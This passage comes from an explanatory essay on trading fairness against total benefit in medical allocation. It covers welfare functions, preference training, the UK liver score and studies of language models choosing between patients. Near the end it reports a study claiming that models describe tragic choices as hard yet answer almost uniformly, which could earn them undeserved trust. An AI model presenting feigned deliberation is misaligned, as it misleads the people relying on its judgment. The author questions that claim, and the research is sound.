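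## How can the trade-off be written into a decision rule?

Once the hospital has settled whose opinions count, someone has to turn those opinions into instructions a computer can follow. The usual tool is a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by combining the benefits to everyone affected. These formulas are easiest to compare when the hospital is dividing something it can split in any proportion, such as nursing time.

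Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of nursing time for two equally large groups of patients. Each hour produces 2 units of benefit in group 1 but only 1 unit in group 2. If group 1 gets *h* hours, the groups' benefits are

$$u_1 = 2h \qquad u_2 = 100 - h$$

The simplest function is the sum, here 100 + *h*. It grows with every hour that group 1 gets, so a hospital that maximises the sum gives group 2 nothing. Maximin counts only the benefit of the group that has less, which is highest when both groups get 66.7 units. The Nash product, 2*h*(100 − *h*), is highest when each group gets 50 hours, which produces 100 units for group 1 and 50 for group 2.

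All three rules belong to one family, known as alpha-fairness:

$$W_\alpha = \frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains that the family runs from the sum, at α = 0, towards maximin as α grows without limit. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms replaces it. Maximising this sum is the same as maximising the Nash product.

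To find the best split for any other α, compare what a little more time would add to the formula on each side. Per hour, it adds $2u_1^{-\alpha}$ if it goes to group 1 and $u_2^{-\alpha}$ if it goes to group 2. At the best split these are equal, which means that

$$\frac{u_1}{u_2} = 2^{1/\alpha}$$

If α is 2, group 1 should get √2, or about 1.41, times as much benefit as group 2. With 100 hours to share, group 1 gets 82.8 units of benefit and group 2 gets 58.6.

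| Rule | Hours for group 1 | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Nash product (α = 1) | 50 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| α = 2 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 58.6 | 141.4 | 29.3% |
| Maximin (α = ∞) | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 33.3% |

The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that a rule gives up. Moving an hour from group 1 to group 2 loses two units and gains one, so the total is 200 minus the hours group 2 gets. Switching from maximizing the sum to maximizing the Nash product accounts for three-quarters of the loss under full equality.

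The Nash product splits the hours equally here. It would still do so if group 1 gained 20 units an hour instead of 2, because every product would be ten times larger and their ranking would stay the same. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this as a practical advantage, since designers don't have to put different kinds of reward on the same scale first. But a hospital using the Nash product would also ignore how much more good its nurses could do in group 1. With α above 1, group 2 gets more than half of the hours because each hour helps it less, which many people would find perverse.

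The hospital also has to decide what counts as benefit. It could apply the Nash product to the health that each group ends up with, not just to what the nurses add. If group 1's patients start with no units of health and group 2's start with 100, the product is 2*h*(200 − *h*). This is largest when group 1 gets all 100 hours, which is also the best allocation under the sum.

### Choosing alpha

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* also gives a way to interpret α. If one patient has twice as much as another, the better-off patient may lose up to $2^\alpha$ units for the worse-off one to gain one unit, at least for small changes. That limit is 1 unit under the sum, 2 under the Nash product and 4 when α is 2. A panel that would accept a loss of up to 3 units has in effect chosen an α of about 1.58.

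The same panel might not accept what an α of 1.58 implies in other cases. If one patient has ten times as much as another, it allows the better-off patient to lose about 38 units for each unit the worse-off patient gains. A single α may not fit all of a person's judgments. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) reports a similar general criticism, that it is often unclear in advance which α suits an application. A and B aren't bargaining, and neither has anything to offer the other. This weakens one possible reason to choose α = 1, which is that the mathematician John Nash derived his product from a set of axioms about bargaining.

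### Sharing out a chance

The hospital can't divide one course of treatment between A and B, but it can divide the chance of getting it. If B's chance is *q*, B can expect 12*q* life-years and A can expect 10(1 − *q*). The alpha-fair rule then sets the odds at

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{12}{10}\right)^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

With α = 1, this is a fair coin toss. With α = ½, it is the lottery weighted by benefit, with odds of 12 to 10 in B's favour. As α approaches zero, B's chance approaches certainty. So someone who prefers the weighted lottery to the coin toss can keep the same kind of theory and use a smaller α.

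As α grows, the odds start to favour A. Maximin gives A a 54.5% chance, because A needs better odds to have the same expected life-years as B. If B stood to gain 40 years, maximin would give A an 80% chance and each patient 8 expected years. The total would be 16, compared with 40 if the hospital treated B. That loss is a good reason not to apply maximin to expected life-years.

Under a threshold rule, the hospital tosses a coin if the difference between the patients' gains is small and otherwise treats the patient who would gain more. The table uses a threshold of three years.

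| Rule | A's chance if B would gain 12 years | Expected life-years | A's chance if B would gain 40 years | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever gains more | 0% | 12 | 0% | 40 |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 11 | 50% | 25 |
| Lottery weighted by benefit | 45.5% | 11.09 | 20% | 34 |
| Threshold of three years | 50% | 11 | 0% | 40 |

Of these rules, only the threshold rule gives A an even chance in the close case without losing any life-years in the lopsided one. It also fits the experiments in which people stopped choosing the coin flip as the extra benefit grew.

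### Where the threshold comes from

One way to set the threshold is to decide how many months of life a fair chance is worth. A coin toss loses, on average, half the difference between the years the two patients would gain, compared with treating the patient who would gain more. If a fair chance is worth 18 months, the hospital should toss a coin whenever the difference is three years or less. The 18-month figure still has to come from moral argument or from the people the hospital consults.

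Another reason for a threshold is that forecasts are unreliable. If the hospital's prognoses are typically wrong by three years, B's predicted two-year advantage may not exist. Forecast error and the value of a fair chance can both justify a three-year threshold, but better forecasts would be a reason to lower it only if it was based on error. A hospital that doesn't record why it chose three years won't know whether to lower the threshold when its forecasts improve.

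Three years is also a strange threshold for patients with little time. If one patient would gain a month and the other two years, the hospital would toss a coin, even though the second would gain 24 times as much. The hospital could use a ratio instead, and toss a coin only if the larger gain is at most 30% greater than the smaller. That works for 10 and 12 years, but it rules out a coin toss between a patient who would gain two days and one who would gain three. Probably no single number will work for every case. If the hospital tossed a coin unless the difference exceeded both thresholds, it would toss one for two and three days, but also for a month and two years.

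Every threshold also creates a jump. If B would gain exactly 13 years, A has a 50% chance of treatment, but if B would gain 13 years and a day, A has none. By the hospital's own standard, holding a lottery and treating B are equally good at the threshold, because at a difference of three years the value of the fair chance equals the benefit lost. But one extra day removes A's whole chance of treatment, which gives B's doctor a strong incentive to raise the estimate of B's gain.

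A steeper weighted lottery avoids the jump. The hospital could raise each patient's years to the tenth power before setting the odds, which is the alpha-fair rule with α = 1/11. A would then have a 50% chance if B also stood to gain 10 years, about 14% if B stood to gain 12, and about one in a million if B stood to gain 40. A one-day difference in expected gain would barely change the odds. However, A's chance in the original case falls from 50% to 14%, and the hospital would have to explain to A's family why it used the tenth power.

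### Limits and strict priorities

Designers can also keep total benefit as the goal but restrict how the system may pursue it. For example, a hospital could maximise the total benefit from nursing, provided that group 2 gets at least 40 units. Group 1 then gets 120 units, for a total of 160. Each unit added to the minimum lowers the total by one.

In this case, no extra weight on group 2's benefits in the sum would produce that result. As the weight rises, all the hours stay with group 1 while it is below 2 and switch to group 2 once it is above 2.

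Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, compares methods like these, which build in priorities from the start, with methods that first map the best available trade-offs and choose among them afterwards. She argues that both reliably find options in which one goal can improve only if another gets worse, so designers need other reasons to choose between the methods. A hospital that has to justify itself to patients has one such reason to map the trade-offs first, because people can then see how much benefit they would give up for each unit of fairness before they commit to a rule.

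A fairness constraint need not reduce accuracy much. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) points out that a model that meets a fairness condition can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but that many models often perform almost equally well, and one of them may already meet the condition. He also warns against assuming that a loss of accuracy means a loss of whatever the model is meant to promote, since that depends on what the model predicts and how people use it.

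The strictest approach is to rank the values and consider a lower one only when the higher ones are tied. If the hospital ranks lives saved first and life-years second, it treats B, because one patient survives either way. If it ranks equal chances first, it tosses a coin even when B would gain 40 years and A a week. Strict priority needs no exchange rate, but it can make the lower value almost irrelevant. When a computer calculates life-years to the nearest day, exact ties are rare, so a hospital that put life-years first and fairness second would almost never toss a coin. Rounding to the nearest five years would create ties, but it would also bring back thresholds, with jumps at 2.5 years, 7.5 years and so on.

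John Hooker and H. Paul Williams proposed a compromise in 2012. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a combination of maximising utility with Rawls's concern for the worst off. For two groups, their function is

$$W = \begin{cases} 2\min(u_1, u_2) + \Delta & \text{if } |u_1 - u_2| \le \Delta \\ u_1 + u_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

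While the groups' benefits are within Δ of each other, the hospital considers only the worse-off group. When the gap is larger, it adds up the benefits. This gives priority to the worst off until helping them requires too great a sacrifice from others. The added Δ makes the two parts of the formula equal when the gap is exactly Δ.

For the nursing hours, the equal split scores 133.3 + Δ and giving everything to group 1 scores 200. The hospital should choose equality if Δ is more than 66.7 and should otherwise give group 2 nothing. Here Δ is the largest total loss the hospital will accept for the sake of equality. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) suggests that Δ may be easier to interpret in practice than α, which seems right. But although the formula has no jump in it, raising Δ from 66 to 67 would make the hospital move two-thirds of its nursing time to group 2.

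The function has another weakness when there are more than two groups. If the worst-off group has 10 units and Δ is 40, the score is the same whether the next group has 12 units or 30, because both are within 40 of the lowest. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have addressed this by also considering the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Duncan McElfresh and John Dickerson adapted the Hooker and Williams approach to kidney exchange, where some patients are much harder to match than others because their immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys.

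### Learning the weights from people

Designers who don't want to choose α or Δ themselves can try to learn a rule from people's choices. Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They asked people to choose between pairs of patient types, defined by age, drinking habits and general health. From the answers, they estimated a weight for each type with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that if two types have weights of 3 and 1, people will choose the first 75% of the time. To break a tie between plans, their algorithm chose the one whose patients had the highest total weight.

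A weight of 3 to 1 describes how often people chose one type of patient over another. Adding up the weights treated them as measures of how strong each patient's claim was. But a 3 to 1 weight doesn't show that people thought one patient's claim was three times as strong, or that they would let a single patient of the first type outweigh two of the second. As with the averaged Moral Machine votes, even a slight preference also decides every close case the same way.

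Developers of language models commonly use the same Bradley–Terry model when they train on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score for each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other:

$$P(\text{B over coin}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_C)}}$$

Here $r_B$ is the reward for advising the hospital to treat B, and $r_C$ is the reward for advising it to toss a coin. If 55% of raters prefer the advice to treat B, then $r_B - r_C$ is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

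The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty and the model began by giving each answer half of the time, the ideal result of training is

$$\frac{P(\text{advise B})}{P(\text{advise coin})} = e^{(r_B - r_C)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the odds are $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of the model's answers advise treating B. A 10-point lead among raters has become a 76-point lead in the model's answers. If 70% of raters had preferred to treat B, more than 99.9% of the answers would advise it. The model would reproduce the raters' split only if β were 1.

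A hospital that followed this model's advice would toss a coin in 12% of cases like this one, giving A a 6% chance of treatment. If it instead followed one randomly chosen rater each time, A's chance would be 22.5%, because 45% of raters wanted a coin toss. Those raters therefore have much less influence on the model's advice than their 45% share.

This happens because the reward model treats the raters as one person who is slightly unsure. That is reasonable when they are all judging which of two summaries is more accurate and sometimes make mistakes, but it poorly describes 55 people who firmly believe in maximising life-years and 45 who firmly believe in fair chances. By default, preference training encodes the majority's view in such a dispute and exaggerates its support, whether the majority favours total benefit or fairness. If 55% of raters had wanted to toss a coin, the model would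 have advised tossing one 88% of the time.

Kim and colleagues have a more basic objection to learning values from people. Like Gabriel, they think that people's preferences can't by themselves establish what is right, and they use the term "mimetic" alignment for machines that simply copy human behaviour or opinion. They give the example of a Pennsylvania convention in 1838, where a plainly wrong majority voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. They prefer to anchor systems in values such as fairness, and cite Hooker and Williams's model as one way to do this. But that model still needs a value for Δ, and Rawls's theory doesn't supply one.

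### Protecting the minority of raters

Max-min training is a proposed remedy for the amplification of majority views. In a version Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, the developer looks for groups of raters with similar preferences, learns a separate reward model for each group, and trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst.

Suppose the first group gets a reward of 1 when the model recommends treating B, and the second gets a reward of 1 when it recommends a coin toss. If the model recommends treating B with probability *p*, the groups' expected rewards are *p* and 1 − *p*, and the smaller of these is highest when *p* is one half. The two groups therefore have equal influence, ignoring any penalty for changing the model's behaviour. The hospital would toss a coin half the time, giving A a 25% chance of treatment.

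But the result would be the same if the second group were 5% or 1% of the raters. Max-min training ignores group size, so the result depends heavily on how the developer divides people into groups. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a coin toss were worth 4 to the second group instead of 1, the rewards would be equal at *p* = 0.8, and the group that cared more would get its way less often. Maximin gives the slower-benefiting patients more nursing hours for the same reason.

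Max-min training is fair to raters, but not necessarily to patients. It protects raters who want to maximise life-years as much as those who want a coin toss. If the raters who favour life-years were the minority, it would make the system treat B more often, leaving A worse off. Max-min training handles disagreement about the rule, so developers who want patients to have fair chances still have to write those chances into the rule.

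### When there is no common scale

Wang thinks all of these methods go wrong by producing a ranking. For someone who finds treating B and tossing a coin incommensurable, no exact exchange rate between fairness and life-years is correct. A system that adds up weighted objectives must still use one, so it always ranks one option above the other or ranks them exactly equal.

Mapping the trade-offs without weighting them, as Bertsimas and colleagues did for donor livers, doesn't identify hard choices either. An option stays on the list unless another option beats it on every measure. Treating B and tossing a coin both stay, but so do preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, Wang's example of a choice no one should find hard.

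Preference data can't easily reveal a hard choice either. The data look the same whether a rater picks "treat B" because she prefers it, because she found the options incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or because she worked her way to a preference by thinking about it. A model that is evenly split between two answers doesn't show that the choice is hard, since it may be uncertain about the facts or rate the options equally good. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would help, because few people could reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

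Wang tentatively proposes giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it reach a verdict only when they all rank the options the same way. For the hospital, the weight on a fair chance could range from six months to two years of life. If the patients' prospects differ by less than a year, every model scores a coin toss higher, and if they differ by more than four years, every model scores treating the patient who would gain more higher. A and B fall in between, so the models' rankings conflict and the system classes the choice as hard. An extra month for B would not resolve the conflict, whereas it would settle the choice if the options were equally good.

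Someone still has to choose the thresholds at each end of the range. But because the hospital can send the cases in between to a doctor, crossing a threshold now changes who decides instead of taking away A's chance all at once. Wang warns that this isn't practical for decisions a system must make quickly or very often, such as those of a self-driving car.

If no doctor is available, the system must still act. Wang thinks that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference, but that current AI agents can only pick arbitrarily because they lack the autonomy to revise their own objectives. Picking at random between treating B and tossing a coin would give A a 25% chance of treatment, which neither side in the dispute proposed. Wang also sees drawbacks in giving machines the autonomy to revise their objectives.

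The argument is convincing as a criticism of presenting a system's weights as uniquely correct, but less so as a reason to avoid exact weights. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour doesn't imply that 31 is wrong in itself. A hospital can likewise choose a value for a fair chance from the reasonable range, as long as it admits that it could have chosen another.

### The UK's liver score

The United Kingdom has used a benefit formula to allocate some donor livers since March 2018. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, software gives most adults on the waiting list a Transplant Benefit Score for each liver from a donor who died from a brain injury. The liver goes first to the matching patient with the highest score, though certain urgent cases take priority. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that livers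 previously went to transplant centres according to geographic zones, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need.

According to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, the health service considered giving livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most life from one. It chose the last. The score is based on the difference between a patient's predicted survival over the next five years with and without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the expected results are more life-years from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

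The scheme turned out to favour older patients. Younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The gap was around 40 days before the scheme, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, which relays the BBC's figures. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argued in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were.

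In modelling of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, the score predicted that patients aged 60 or over would typically survive 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For patients aged 25 to 49, it predicted 861 days without and 1,573 with. The median score was therefore almost twice as high in the older group, at 1,317 compared with 706, although the two groups were about equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

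The predictions with a transplant are so similar partly because the score counts only the first five years. A 35-year-old might live 2 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old might live 6 months without one and 12 years with one. The younger patient would gain 28 years and the older one 11.5. But within the first five years, the younger patient gains only 3 years and the older one 4.5, so the older patient gets the liver.

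If younger patients would live much longer after a transplant, a rule that counted all their years might favour them, and so might many people's idea of fairness, so the scheme is not simply a case of total benefit winning over fairness. This illustrates Fazelpour's warning, because a model can predict five-year benefit accurately and still be a poor guide to the benefit that people care about. But forecasts over 30 years would be much worse than the current predictions, which the British Liver Trust already calls a "best guess", and counting every year could push older patients to the back of the queue.

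NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives. This defence has some merit. The death rate on the waiting list became more equal across age groups after the scheme began, and someone who thinks fairness means an equal risk of dying while waiting could count that as an improvement. The official monitoring figures are less clear about lives saved overall. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports that between 6% and 12% of patients in each yearly group died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, and a before-and-after comparison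 can't show what would have happened under the old rules.

The same review shows how much depends on small decisions in the software. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes included an untested change that affected which liver patients appeared on the list of offers. The change took eight days to remove. In October 2022, statisticians updated the estimates behind the score, and in May 2023 they set one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

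The scheme also includes a lottery. The health service doesn't calculate a benefit score for patients with some conditions, so the software ranks them by waiting time instead. Because the designers had no common scale for comparing these patients with the rest, they gave each group a fixed share of the chances. The software randomly assigns about 10% of the livers that reach this stage to the smaller group, which amounted to 491 of 4,910 livers in the period to September 2025.

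Patients' groups have pressed for changes to the main score. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for independent experts to review the algorithm and for the health service to explain it openly, because the weight it gives to each factor was unclear. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties, so its members are among those most likely to be disadvantaged by how the score treats age.

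A committee reviewing the scheme largely agreed that it needed to change. The charity PSC Support welcomed the committee's recommendations for a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and would not use age as an unadjusted factor, in *NLOS*, its September 2025 statement on the draft report. It also supported an appeals process and a tool for people to calculate their own priority. Moving from benefit to need would change the formula's goal as well as its weights, and bring it closer to giving priority to the worst off. The drawback, as the British Liver Trust explains, is that the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant.

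NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the official policy that took effect in October 2025, still included the old scheme. In the organisation's *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would follow.

Doctors at the transplant centres still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants under the scheme. PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can use them to help patients whom the score disadvantages. It wants doctors to keep that discretion until the new formula is in place and there is proof that it doesn't unfairly disadvantage anyone.

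## What do current AI systems do in such cases?

The UK's liver score follows a formula its designers wrote down, but language models like ChatGPT and Claude have no such formula. To learn how these models share scarce goods, researchers give them cases and record the answers, which don't fit any one moral theory. Models nearly always pick a patient in some experiments and nearly always choose at random in others, apparently depending on how the patients differ.

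### Choosing who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models, all released in 2025 or earlier, the kind of case that McElfresh and colleagues had given to people. The set has 14 pairs of patients who need the same kidney. In nine of the pairs, the patients differ only in age, drinking or number of dependants. Each model went through the set 60 times.

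Like the majority of people, the models mostly preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. People also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o agreed with people about dependants only when the patients did not also differ in age or drinking.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice for a given pair of patients, while the share of a model's answers that went against its own usual choice ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across 10,000 such pairs, the less popular patient would get the kidney about 1,700 times if a different participant decided each one, whereas the patient Llama usually passed over would get it about 24 times if Llama decided them all.

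Asking one model 60 times differs from asking 60 people, and one person asked 60 times would probably be fairly consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult the same model every time, so the hospital's patients would face the spread of that model's answers.

People chose to toss a coin in about 30% of decisions when McElfresh and colleagues gave them that option. The models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, but still far less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but the models rarely used those either.

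The study also included pairs of patients from earlier research on which people disagreed. When more than 90% of people chose the same patient, the models nearly always chose that patient too. In the contested pairs, most models often chose the patient that most people had not. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to obesity and time spent waiting.

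This is the most direct evidence on how these models would choose between A and B, and it suggests that they would treat B. Years gained measure total benefit, while giving weight to waiting time is one way to be fair to people who have queued. But the patients in these pairs differed in several ways at once, so the results don't show what a model would do if two otherwise identical patients would gain 10 and 12 years.

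Some models followed a strict ranking of values that nobody had deliberately given them. In another set of cases, both DeepSeek models always chose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, however much the younger patient drank and even if that patient had cancer in remission. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages. People, like the DeepSeek models, usually put age first, but some switched to the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and was in poor health.

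Other preferences depended on how the researchers presented the cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its usual choice in 36% of pairs when the researchers removed the earlier questions from the conversation, and in 36% when they described the second patient first. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its choice in either test. Most changes involved dependants, the feature on which the models already disagreed with people.

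The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When two patients differed only by one drink a day, GPT-4o always chose the lighter drinker at the default temperature, but always chose the heavier drinker at both a lower and a higher one. Randomness alone can't produce that pattern, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

### Training models on people's choices

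Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned, or further trained, four smaller models on the choices of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. They trained on 30 of each person's choices and tested on the other 10. Qwen 3 14B did best. Its accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 58% to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when people could also toss a coin. These are large gains, but a decision tree, a simple statistical model trained only on these data, scored 78% and 64%.

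None of the four models chose to toss a coin before fine-tuning, and all did fairly often afterwards. But more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they failed to toss a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed one. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not teach the models when indecision is appropriate.

That may be too harsh. The models were given a description of the patients but no information about the person judging them. Suppose 30% of people toss a coin for every pair and the rest never do. A model that tosses at random a quarter of the time will then disagree with the person in 70% of its own tosses and miss 75% of the person's. The models' scores were close to these figures. Dickerson and colleagues also report that people's coin tosses were spread fairly evenly across the pairs, so the models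 may have had little to learn beyond how often people toss.

### When neither patient would gain more

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study, found almost the opposite behaviour. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In its scenario, two patients need the same kidney. One has no history of unhealthy behaviour, and the other used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. The model can give the kidney to either patient or decide at random.

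In the human study that supplied the cases, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient with no such history, 3.2% gave it to the other patient, and the remaining 29% or so chose at random. Most model configurations chose at random nearly every time. Those with extended reasoning picked the patient with the healthier history in 9.4% of cases, compared with 24.7% for those without it.

The models did not excuse the other patient. In a related set of cases, they rated such patients' responsibility for their behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated allocation based on that behaviour as much more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues call this difference a judgment–consequence gap. The two judgments can be consistent, because someone can hold a smoker responsible for smoking and still think that a hospital shouldn't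 punish him for it.

The models' written reasoning mostly fits this interpretation. When a model rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random, its reasoning usually mentioned that responsibility but gave fairness or equal treatment as grounds for disregarding it. But written reasoning does not always reliably show what produced the answer.

These models chose at random, whereas those in the kidney study almost never tossed a coin. Hosseini and colleagues first checked whether the wording was responsible, but calling the option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made no real difference. They attribute the contrast to the cases, because here the patients were otherwise identical and the unhealthy behaviour did not affect their medical prospects. In the kidney study, it was reasonable to assume that an 18-year-old had more years to gain than a 55-year-old, or that a heavy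 drinker would do worse after a transplant.

So models may choose a lottery when the patients' prospects are equal, and pick a patient when one seems likely to benefit more. But the second study also used newer models, so changes in training could partly explain the difference. Running the same models on both sets of cases would separate the effect of the cases from the effect of training.

A version about hip replacement offers slight support for the explanation based on prospects. In this version, smoking made recovery from surgery harder but did not cause the illness, so the smoker could be expected to benefit less from treatment. On average, the models chose the non-smoker in 23% of hip cases, compared with 16% of kidney cases and 12% of lung cancer cases. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning chose at random in every kidney and lung case but picked the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases.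 However, the average increase came from only a few models and was not statistically significant.

This experiment does not test whether models put fairness ahead of total benefit. The patients had equal prospects, so choosing between them at random sacrificed no expected life-years. The models only had to put equal treatment ahead of the idea that people should bear the consequences of their own behaviour. Many readily chose a lottery under these conditions, but the experiment does not show whether they would still do so if it meant giving up an expected year of life. Researchers could test this by gradually raising B's advantage from a week to 30 years and recording when each model stops choosing the coin flip.

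Not every model chose the lottery most often. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with the healthier history and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but gave the kidney to the other patient about 20% of the time. A hospital that replaced one model with another could therefore change its policy on who gets treatment without anyone deciding to.

### Equal shares and envy

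Other research finds that models favour equality. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) compared how 11 models chose between four principles of medical ethics, including justice, doing good for patients and avoiding harm. All 11 chose justice most often. In their answers, justice mostly meant distributing resources equally, and less often giving more to people with greater need.

These two kinds of justice can conflict. If a few patients have a severe and expensive disease, an equal share of the budget may be far too little for them. For A and B, equal distribution would mean a coin toss, while priority to the worse off could mean choosing one of them without a toss. A model that puts "justice" first could therefore recommend either.

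In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) made the model one of the recipients. It plays one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the pirate, who gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73 and has to say whether this share is acceptable. The share is proportional, meaning that it is worth at least a quarter of the total ($59). It is also envy-free if no other pirate's share is worth more to the pirate who is judging.

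Han and colleagues compared seven models with 150 people who had judged the same cases. The table shows how often people and three of the models accepted their share. The first two columns cover shares that met a weaker standard than envy-freeness.

| Who judged the share | Saw only their own items | Saw everyone's items | Asked if the share was acceptable | Asked whether to keep it or swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
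| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, was much stricter than people. When shown everyone's items, it became less likely to accept its share, probably because it could then compare that share with one it would choose instead. People became slightly more likely to accept theirs.

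If models judged patients' chances by the same standard as shares of treasure, they would favour an even coin toss between A and B. Each patient would have a 50% chance, so neither would want to swap. In a lottery weighted by life-years, A would have about a 45% chance and would prefer B's 55%. This is only a guess about what models would do, because Han and colleagues did not offer any lotteries, and dividing treasure among pirates is not much like choosing between dying patients.

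The models also favored efficiency, at least when swapping shares would leave neither pirate worse off. In those cases, every model swapped more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half of the time. However, a substantial fraction of people accepted swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

The standard the models used depended on how Han and colleagues asked the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models whose reasoning the researchers examined usually checked whether it was proportional or envy-free. When asked whether they would like to swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, except when the shares were already envy-free. In a hospital, a doctor who asks a model whether it would be fair to treat B might similarly get an answer about equal treatment, while a colleague who asks which patient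 would benefit more might get one about life-years.

Fine-tuning worked less well here than in the kidney study. Phi-4 improved on some questions by copying the most common human answer, without learning to tell fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3 27B became over 40% less accurate on questions about swapping. Han and colleagues think that the available collections of human judgments are too small for fine-tuning to work better.

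### Certainty in tragic choices

Models can also give uniform answers to choices they describe as difficult. *Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek in April 2025, running each one 15 times. In one case, the head of a company can afford to make a factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution, but not both. Psychologists call this a tragic trade-off because each option gives up something people treat as sacred. The study compared it with "taboo" trade-offs between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as safety against profit, and with "routine" ones, such as better pay against a shorter commute.

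In 52 of the 60 runs, the models chose the first option in the tragic trade-off, which was worker safety or flood prevention, depending on the version. In earlier studies, people had split roughly evenly. But the models rated the tragic choices as hard, at 4.69 on average compared with 2.30 for the taboo ones. Hubbard and colleagues argue that a model that appears to struggle with a choice but nearly always gives the same answer may gain undeserved trust.

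The accusation seems too strong. The models answered on a sliding scale, where a lower number meant a firmer choice of the first option. They averaged 1.48 for taboo trade-offs, 2.65 for tragic ones and 3.45 for routine ones. In the tragic cases they usually leaned the same way, but much less firmly than when the choice was easy. Someone can also sincerely find a choice hard and still make it consistently. For example, a doctor may always treat the patient with more years to gain and be distressed every time.

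Some of the apparent consensus about worker safety may come from the order of the options. In the routine trade-offs, where neither option was morally better, the models chose the first option in 26 runs and the second in three. Reversing the options would test whether models tend to favour whichever comes first.

### No general utilitarian bias

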